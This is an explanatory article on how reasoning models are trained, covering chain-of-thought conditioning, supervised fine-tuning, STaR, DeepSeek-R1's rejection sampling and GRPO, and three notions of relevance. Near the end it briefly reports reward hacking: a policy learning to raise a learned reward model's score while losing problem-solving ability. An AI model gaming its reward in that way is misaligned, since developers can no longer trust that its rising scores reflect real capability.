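# How reasoning models are trained to write intermediate steps, and how relevance is rewarded

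## How a model's own reasoning becomes part of its input

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought, or simply the chain. It may be one line for a sum or thousands of words for a hard problem in mathematics or programming. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) advises against taking "reasoning" literally and uses the term for any model that outputs a trace working through a task step by step. The training methods do not depend on how closely such a trace resembles human reasoning.

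A language model predicts each piece of text from all the text before it, including its own output. A finished chain of reasoning is therefore part of the input from which the model predicts the answer, and a developer can improve the answers by changing the chains that the model tends to write. To do this, the developer needs a signal that separates helpful chains from useless or misleading ones. Developers have tried written examples, checks on the final answer, scores for individual steps, and the probability that the model gives a known answer after the chain. For long inputs, some have also rewarded the model for choosing the right passages. No single standard method is called "reward for relevance", and the word "relevance" covers at least three different measurements.

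Writing intermediate steps began as a prompting technique. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models would write useful intermediate steps, without further training, if the prompt included a few worked examples. OpenAI then made the chain a target of training with o1, introduced in September 2024. The model averaged 74% on that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited reinforcement learning on the chain but gave no recipe, and the company kept the raw chains from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 and published a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), centred on a reward for the final answer. By July 2026, reasoning models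 were a standard part of model releases, according to Raschka. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released that month, came in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how much reasoning to do. OpenAI has since deprecated o1.

### Predicting text from text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one of them, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Predicting from the text so far in this way is called conditioning. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

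p(response | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given". *AdaptThink* (2025) applies this product to everything that a reasoning model writes, treating the chain, the marker that ends it and the answer as one sequence sampled from one distribution. When the chain is complete, the model samples the first token of the answer the same way it sampled the tokens of the chain, and no separate program takes over.

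In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model was asked how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. The prompt also included a sample question about tennis balls, with its answer. When the sample answer gave only the final number, the model answered 27. When the sample answer showed its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. By the time it had to produce the final number, its input already contained "3 + 6", so the remaining prediction was easy.

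If conditioning explains the gain, the chain should help only when it comes before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The models did about as well when they wrote the reasoning after the answer as when they wrote none. They also did no better when they replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation needed, so the extra tokens alone did not produce the improvement. Both results come from 2022 models that had only been shown examples in a prompt, and a model trained at length on its chains might behave differently. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than when they answered directly.

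### What a response looks like

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, use a response format called harmony, in which markers assign each stretch of output to a "channel". The documentation from OpenAI gives the output for the question "What is 2 + 2?":

| Part of the output | Channel | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | analysis | User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer. |
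| Answer | final | 2 + 2 = 4. |

DeepSeek used a simpler scheme for the same purpose. Its prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The markers are special tokens, but the text between them is ordinary text (Ronacher, 2026, *What Is Reasoning*). Software reads the markers and sends the reasoning to a different place from the answer. In gpt-oss, a short line of text in the instructions before the conversation, such as "Reasoning: low", controls even the amount of reasoning. The model learned in training to write less after reading that line.

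A chain should usually be dropped from the input once the model has given its final answer. If the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?", the new input should contain the first question and the answer "2 + 2 = 4", but not the chain. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* makes an exception for tools, because the model can call a tool in the middle of its reasoning. For example, when asked for the weather in San Francisco, the model writes in its chain that it needs the weather function, and then calls it. The function returns 20 degrees. The next input contains both that result and the chain, so the model can continue reasoning from where it stopped.

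### Imitation and reward

A language model trained only on large amounts of general text continues a prompt with whatever text is likely to come next. It may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" This example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in the RLHF Book, a textbook on training language models. Developers have two main ways of turning such a model into one that reasons and then answers.

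Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. The developer supplies a question and a complete response, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make each response token more probable given the question and the response tokens before it. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(token | everything before it) over the response. The sum usually excludes the question's tokens, since the aim is to produce responses, not to predict what users will ask. If the example includes a chain of thought, every token in the chain is a target, including those in clumsy sentences as well as decisive ones.

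Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own output. The model is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over the texts it may write. One complete response sampled from it, including both the chain and the answer, is a rollout. A rule, a program or another model then assigns the rollout a number, called the reward, and training makes rollouts with higher rewards more probable. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, another chapter of the same textbook, illustrates the reward with a question about the sum of the primes below 20. The response lists the primes, adds them one at a time and puts 77 in a box. A checking program extracts the number from the box, compares it with the stored answer and returns 1 if they match, as they do here, and 0 otherwise.

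The developer only needs a way to check the answer for this, not a written chain of reasoning. Lambert summarizes the procedure as a cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the parameters towards the correct answers, and repeat on the same questions. Fine-tuning on examples typically goes through the data once or twice, whereas this kind of reinforcement learning can go through a small set of questions hundreds or thousands of times.

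The drawback is that rewarding only the final answer gives a much coarser signal. A response to the question about primes might list them, digress into the history of number theory, and then reach 77, and its reward would still be 1. That reward doesn't show that the digression was useless. Working out which parts of a rollout earned the reward is the problem of credit assignment, and much of the research on training chains addresses it.

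### The probability of answering through a chain

A short formula connects the chain to the answer. Let q be the question, z a chain and a an answer. Then

p(a|q) = Σ_z p(z|q) p(a|q,z)

Here p(z|q) is the probability that the model writes chain z given question q, and p(a|q,z) is the probability that it then gives answer a. The sum Σ_z is over every chain the model could write. The formula is older than reasoning models. *Elaboration-Generating Commonsense Question Answering at Scale* (2022) used it for multiple-choice questions, with a short piece of generated background knowledge in place of the chain.

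Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, distinguish this sum from the probability that the same model gives the answer without a chain. The two values can differ greatly. A chain helps when writing it and then answering from it are each easier than answering directly, so that "a difficult inference is broken down into a chain of easier ones", as *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) puts it.

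As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes three kinds of reasoning chain for a question. Useful chains lead to the right answer with probability 0.9. Idle chains restate the question and leave the probability at 0.3, the same as with no chain. Misleading chains contain a plausible mistake and lower the probability to 0.05. Suppose also that training changes only how often the model writes each kind.

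| Kind of chain (invented figures) | Chance of the right answer | Share before training | Contribution before | Share after training | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Idle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Misleading | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | about 0.77 |

Training raises the model's accuracy from 55% to about 77%, compared with 30% without a chain. The whole gain comes from the change in the mix of chains, because the model has become no better at drawing an answer from any given chain. Training could also improve the other factor, p(a|q,z), but the possible gain is smaller in this example. With the old mix, accuracy would rise only to 60% even if useful chains always led to the right answer. A bad enough mix makes chains harmful. With shares of 10%, 10% and 80%, accuracy falls to 16%,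 well below the 30% without a chain. Something similar may have happened to the small models that Wei and colleagues tested.

The formula also indicates the direction in which training should change the model. Before training, useful chains contributed 0.45 of the 0.55 probability of a right answer, or 82%. Idle chains contributed 16% and misleading ones 2%. These shares form the posterior, the distribution of chains given that the answer was right. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) shows that, when a fixed rule reads the answer off the chain, the direction of change that most increases log p(a|q) is the one that makes chains drawn from the posterior more probable. In the example, a model that produced chains in the posterior shares would answer correctly with probability 0.79.

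Idle chains keep a share of 16% in that calculation. They don't help the model answer, but it is still right after 30% of them, and a method based only on whether the answer was right credits every chain that came before a right answer, including these.

Nobody can compute the sum for a real model because there are far too many possible chains, which is why Zhou and colleagues call the objective intractable. Training uses samples instead. DeepSeek drew 16 responses per question. With the invented figures above, about nine of those would be right at the start of training.

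### Three measures of relevance

One meaning of "relevant" suggested by the formula is that a chain raises the probability of the right answer. We can measure this by comparing p(a|q,z), where a is the known right answer, with the probability of the same answer without the chain. In the table, useful chains raise the probability by a wide margin, idle ones don't change it, and misleading ones lower it.

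Another measure is whether the model's answer depends on its chain, regardless of whether the answer is correct. A researcher cuts the chain short, inserts a mistake or swaps in other text, then lets the model finish. If the answer changes, the chain has causal importance. Such experiments have become their own line of research into whether models rely on the reasoning they write.

When the input includes a long document, relevance can also mean that the chain draws on the passages that bear on the question. Checking this requires knowing which passages those are, but not looking at the answer. *RuPLaR* (2026) uses a looser version of this idea. It trains a model to compress each reasoning step into a single vector of numbers and adds a training term that ties each step to the original question, to keep the reasoning from drifting. A step can still be wrong or unnecessary even if it stays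 on topic.

These measures can easily disagree. In another invented case, a user supplies a long contract and asks how many days the supplier has to deliver an overseas order. Clause 4 allows 30 days, but clause 31 extends this to 45 for orders from abroad, so the right answer is 45. The model's chain quotes clause 31 and concludes that the limit is 45 days, and the model answers 45. Judged by its use of the document, the chain is faultless. But suppose the model gives 45 with probability 0.97 when it writes no chain, and still answers 45 after a researcher replaces the quotation with clause 4. Then the chain barely raised the probability of the right answer, and the answer did not depend on it. The model could predict the answer directly from the contract. The term p(a|q,z) allows for this because it conditions on the question and its documents as well as on the chain.

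A model's answer can depend more on a worse chain. Suppose the model quotes only clause 4 and answers 30, then switches to 45 when a researcher edits clause 31 into the chain. The answer depends heavily on the chain, even though the original chain omitted the relevant clause and led to a wrong answer.

None of the three measures is the same as correctness. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in right answers and found two that had reached them by coincidence, through faulty reasoning. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were correct apart from a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) argue that the ordinary practice of conditioning on a chain hides this gap, because it amounts to treating the chain as true. They add that when developers derive scores for single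 steps from final answers alone, the scores measure how useful a step was for reaching the answer, so they can reward a step that is useful but false.

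## Training on written reasoning examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses none of these three measures of relevance. The penalty for each token of an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is large when p is low and close to zero when p is close to 1, whether or not the token helps reach the answer.

In an invented example, the written chain begins "Hmm, let me see. 23 − 20 = 3." A model that rarely writes in this style might give "Hmm" a probability of 0.02, for a penalty of 3.9. After "23 − 20 =", it might give "3" a probability of 0.95, for a penalty of 0.05. The penalty for "Hmm" is nearly eighty times larger, although removing the word would not affect the reasoning. Early in training, much of the change is therefore likely to be in tone and layout.

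People can write the reasoning examples, but this is slow, and they tend to leave out the dead ends. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written responses often lack explicit reflection and checking, so a model trained on them has no examples of those steps to learn from. The alternative is to have a model write the chains and keep only some of them.

### STaR and the right-answer filter

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned this idea into a loop. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. The method needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten written chains to start from. One round goes as follows:

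1. The program puts the worked examples in front of each question, and the model writes a chain and an answer.
2. The program keeps every chain whose answer matches the stored one.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asks again. If the new chain ends in the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
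4. The program fine-tunes the original model on all the chains it kept. The resulting model writes the chains for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Each one restarts from the original model, to avoid overfitting.

Without the third step, the loop stalls because a question that the model always fails never supplies an example. Working backwards from a known answer is easier than finding it. In one of the hinted prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as the correct option. The reasoning that follows is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense of the options.

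Apart from the hints, the loop approximates reinforcement learning, as Zelikman and colleagues point out. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The update is then the average, over sampled chains z and answers a, of

reward × ∇ log p(z, a | q)

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the parameters. A chain with a wrong answer is multiplied by zero, which has the same effect as deleting it. What remains is ordinary imitation of the survivors. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes the loss accordingly, over the chain and the answer together and only for the filtered set. The final answer decides whether a chain gets into the set, and after that every token in it is a target, the digressions included.

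Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 72.5%. The same model scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 36.6% with only worked examples in its prompt. A fine-tuned model thirty times larger scored 73.0%. The loop was also tested on adding numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% right overall, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums without written reasoning steps.

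The method relies on chains with right answers being better than chains with wrong ones. On average they probably are, but plenty of bad reasoning gets through. A model that guesses at random on a five-option question is right one time in five, and its chain then goes into the training set even if the reasoning is bad. The two chains that Wei and colleagues found to be right by coincidence would also have passed. Hints weaken the check further, because a model that has just read the answer can give it after almost any argument.

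Repeating the filtering removes some of this. With the invented figures from the opening section, one round leaves 82% useful chains, 16% idle ones and 2% misleading ones. If the fine-tuned model reproduces those shares and the program filters its chains again, the idle share falls to about 6%, because an idle chain ends in a right answer only a third as often as a useful one. Further rounds will not remove a false step that doesn't harm the answer, because it passes the filter as often as a true step would.

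### The supervised stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek applied the same kind of filter on a much larger scale, in a procedure it calls rejection sampling. It drew several responses to each question and discarded those that failed a check. R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning.

The first round, called the cold start, used only thousands of examples. Their chains came from R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its chains were difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of the chains in a conversational style, a language model used those rewrites as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results.

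DeepSeek says it did this work for product reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes it to the company's engineering choices, not to any human-like intelligence in the model.

After the cold start, the model scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but it scored 71.7% on a test of following format instructions, far above R1-Zero's 46.6%. DeepSeek attributes the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. The AIME score was still a large improvement, because DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3-Base, the general model from which R1-Zero also started, rather than R1-Zero itself, and R1-Zero scored only 15.6% at the beginning of its training. Fine-tuning on a few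 thousand filtered and edited chains therefore produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made over more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

For the second round, DeepSeek sampled from the model produced by the first reinforcement learning stage. When a rule could not check an answer, the company's V3 model compared it with the accepted answer stored with the question. DeepSeek also removed reasoning chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a chain for some of these, but a simple "hello" got a reply without one. Mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the final answer that was checked made up a tiny part of each.

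DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set. AIME accuracy rose from 74.0% before this round to 78.1% after it. The score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose more, from 25.6% to 44.8%.

The company then used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. Training a small model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. The company did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of them answered correctly, with two other models for comparison.

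| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
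| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o in mathematics but lost to it in science and programming. Imitating long chains seems to help most where the student model already has the knowledge the chains require.

The last row shows a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. The distilled model of the same size did better on every test. The comparison does not hold total compute equal, since the examples came from a 671-billion-parameter model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that a developer with access to a strong reasoning model should start by training on its examples. DeepSeek adds that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale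 reinforcement learning.

### What the examples teach

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, showed that a model can improve its reasoning with relatively few examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Changing fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well as changing all of them, which they took as a sign that the model was learning a pattern of reasoning more than new knowledge.

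They then made deliberately damaged versions of a set of 4,618 correct responses to mathematics problems, written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and trained a fresh copy of the Qwen model on each version. Some versions changed the content of the steps but kept their order. Others kept the wording but shuffled the steps, deleted some or inserted extra ones. These structural changes applied only to the reasoning chain, not to the solution after it. Scores are percentages, and the average covers four mathematics benchmarks.

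| Training examples | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Responses with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
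| Steps inserted throughout | 44.5 | 10.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of single steps has little effect. The evidence supports the first claim well. Shuffling the steps wiped out the whole gain from training, and deleting or inserting steps left the model worse than it was before training. A plausible explanation is that a step in a shuffled chain may come before the result it relies on, so the model practises predicting steps from text that does not support them.

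A model trained on examples with two-thirds of the steps deleted used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5%, lower than the original's.

The claim about content needs more care. The AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing all of them (63.0%), while removing half gave 65.9%. Differences of three points between versions may therefore be noise, so wrong answers could do no damage, or about twice as much as the table shows.

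A response with a wrong final answer can also contain mostly sound steps. Nearly half of the wrong chains that Wei and colleagues examined were correct apart from a slip. When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, one replacement in ten matches the original, so the right digit still appears in 37% of cases and each wrong digit in only 7%. A model that picks the most likely digit would still calculate correctly. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model can't learn which is right, which may be why the score fell to 2.7%. If so, the model tolerates errors in the content as long as they average out.

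In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example held a maze, a written record of a search algorithm's steps, and the path. In one version, the group gave every maze the record from a different maze, which made the record irrelevant to the problem. These models solved about as many mazes as models trained on the proper records, and they solved more on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on the proper records often wrote an invalid record before a correct path.

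This result need not conflict with the shuffling results, because a record borrowed from another maze is still coherent from beginning to end. Both experiments fit the idea that a chain's internal order can matter more in training than its truth. It is uncertain how far either result generalises. The maze models were small and wrote records in a fixed notation for one narrow task. The Qwen model in the table was large and already solved 84.8% of the MATH-500 problems before this training, so it did not need to learn much mathematics from the examples. A model without that background may depend much more on the content of the steps.

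### Starting from part of a solution

Filtering a model's own chains keeps the examples close to its usual style, but produces none for questions the model never gets right. Someone else's solutions can cover those questions, but the model assigns that text a low probability and learns poorly from it. STaR's hints were one compromise. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which the model sees the beginning of a correct reference solution and writes the rest. If the continuation reaches the right answer, the program trains the model on the combined text. Otherwise, it uses the reference.

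The difficulty is deciding how much to reveal. A long opening makes success likely but leaves most of the text in someone else's words, while a short one often ends in failure. Wang and colleagues take as their ideal the chains that the model would write by itself and get right, which is the posterior from the opening section. They then measure how far the training texts are from that ideal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single continuation it comes to

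log(p / π(r)) − d·S + (1 − d)·log(1 − d)

Here p is the probability that the model solves the question unaided, and π(r) is the probability that it writes the reference word for word. Neither depends on where the opening ends, and the last term always lies between about −0.37 and 0, so the best opening is roughly the one with the largest d·S. Here d is the probability that the model completes the opening correctly in its own way, and S is the surprisal of the part it replaces, which is −log of the probability that the model would have written that part.

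Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole reference has a surprisal of 200. With no opening, the model succeeds 1% of the time, so the product of surprisal and success rate is 2. With an opening that leaves a surprisal of 20, it succeeds 90% of the time, and the product is 18. With an opening that leaves a surprisal of 100, it succeeds 40% of the time, and the product is 40. The third option is the best because its product is highest, although the second succeeds more often.

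Estimating d for every opening of every question is impractical, so the method, Adaptive Reference Guidance, chooses among a few levels of help that all questions share. A successful continuation's score is the share of the surprisal that it replaced, and a failed one scores zero. The program gradually favours the levels with higher scores. Late in one training run, continuations with about a quarter of the surprisal left to replace succeeded 44% of the time, and those with about half left succeeded 24% of the time. The continuations with about half left still had the higher average score, 0.099 against 0.080, and by the end the program chose that level most often.

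Wang and colleagues used the method inside a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares eight responses to the same question. When all eight are wrong, comparing them doesn't show what a better response would look like. The program then tries eight continuations and replaces up to four of the failures with correct texts. As in STaR, the model trains on these texts paired with the original question, with no sign that it had help.

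They tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on five sets of 30 competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts was right. With the new method, the smaller model solved 101 of the 150 problems, compared with 96 after the same reinforcement learning without reference solutions. The larger model solved 105, compared with 94. The best rival methods, which also used reference solutions, solved 100 with the smaller model and 101 with the larger. On average accuracy per attempt, the new method came close to the strongest rival but did not beat it.

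When Wang and colleagues inserted the reference itself into every failed group, with no continuation, the smaller model solved 85 problems, 11 fewer than with no reference. This is fairly good evidence that a correct solution can be a poor example for a model that would not have written it. A second comparison is a reason for caution about the smaller differences. When they spent the eight extra attempts on fresh responses without help, the model solved 90 problems, fewer than with no extra attempts, and it is hard to see why more of the model's own correct examples should hurt. Some of that gap may be chance variation between training runs, and the one-problem lead over the best rival on the smaller model is well within such variation.

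## Training with a reward for the final answer

Without written solutions to imitate, a model can still learn from an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. When a fixed rule or software tests determine the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero.

This reward measures relevance only indirectly, by whether a right answer follows the chain.

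### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a single question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses, each with its own chain and answer.
2. A program gives each response a reward.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, a number that measures how much better the response did than its group.
4. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable.

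The advantage of response i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the group has four responses and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

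| Right answers in a group of four | Advantage of each right response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot. In a group of 16, a single right response has an advantage of 3.87.

When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that step. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that this concentrates training on questions at the edge of the model's ability, and that the signal fades as the model becomes consistent. Equal rewards are especially common for very hard questions. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, 85% of its groups of 16 responses will contain no right answer, while for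 a question it solves 95% of the time, 44% of groups will contain only right answers.

Developers have several ways around this. One is to insert reference solutions into failed groups, as Wang and colleagues did. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a simpler method for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, sampling again whenever a group's rewards are all equal. *VeriGate* (2026) falls back on scores for single steps when every answer in the group is wrong.

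The final step of GRPO includes two restraints. For each response, training increases

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·D

Here ρ is the probability of the response under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The two models differ because sampling is slow, so developers use each batch of samples for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 smaller batches and updated the model after each one, so the model had changed 15 times by the last batch.

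The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective gives no further incentive to raise the probability of a good response once it has risen by 20%, or to lower that of a bad one once it has fallen by 20%. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10. Taken literally, the formula then lets a good response become eleven times as probable before the limit applies, and it sets no lower limit, because ρ cannot fall below zero. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low ε discards the learning signal from many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

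The other restraint, β·D, penalizes drift from a fixed copy of the model, called the reference model. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If x is the response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one, then D = x − log x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If a response is twice as probable under the current model as under the reference model, D is about 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty for that response is about 0.0002, tiny next to an advantage of 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model move a long way over the whole run. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty in their training, citing recent work in which removing it made little difference.

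### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The accuracy score depended on the answer. For mathematics, a program compared the boxed number or expression with the stored answer, and for programming, it compiled the code and ran test cases. The format score depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for these tasks because a model in training tends to find and exploit the errors of a model that scores it, which is a form of reward hacking. The company also chose not to score individual steps.

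The formula implies that, with equal weights, the model can learn only formatting from a question it cannot yet solve. If four responses are all wrong and one of them also breaks the format, the three correctly formatted responses each get an advantage of 0.58. Once every response in a group has the right format, the format score adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out.

A question is useful for this training only if a program can reliably check the answer. DeepSeek therefore left mathematical proofs out of its collection of reasoning questions, because their correctness is hard to determine. The collection included 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. For R1's cold start, DeepSeek collected several thousand contest problems without public tests and had a language model write programs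 that generated test inputs. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept a selection that exposed mistakes in known wrong solutions. Even with reliable checking, a blind guess on the science questions earns the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time, because each question has four to eight options.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek counts this as 1.6 passes through its questions, far fewer than the hundreds Lambert describes for developers who reuse small question sets. DeepSeek limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when it doubled the limit, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek estimates that it cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor per hour and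 excluding the much larger job of training V3-Base.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final model reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH collection rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model could have seen the AIME problems before, since the exam took place early in 2024 and V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024. DeepSeek took its mathematics questions for reinforcement learning only from competitions before 2023 and removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, though it acknowledges that paraphrases could have remained. The base model's starting score of only 15.6% on the same exam counts against memorization as the main explanation, as does R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad, which took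 place after the cutoff.

### DeepSeek-R1's two reinforcement learning stages

R1, the version for users, had a stage of reinforcement learning after each of its two supervised rounds. The first stage kept the rule-based rewards and added a small reward for staying in one language. The model improved mainly at tasks the rule-based rewards could check. AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, and the model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,534 to 1,687. Scores on two tests of general helpfulness changed less, with AlpacaEval rising from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard falling from 77.0 to 73.2.

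The second stage, after the large round of fine-tuning, lasted 1,700 steps and was meant to make the model helpful and harmless as well. No rule can check whether a poem is good or a reply is safe, so for such requests DeepSeek trained reward models:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek's V3 model compared each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones.
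- The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

The helpfulness model scored only the text after the chain, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. The safety model scored the whole response, including the chain, so the content of the reasoning directly affected the reward on the prompts it scored.

DeepSeek used the general requests and these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces fell. The policy was learning to get higher scores from the reward model and losing some of its ability to solve problems. The short exposure at the end was a compromise, but it still changed the model considerably. Across the whole second stage, AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from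 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%.

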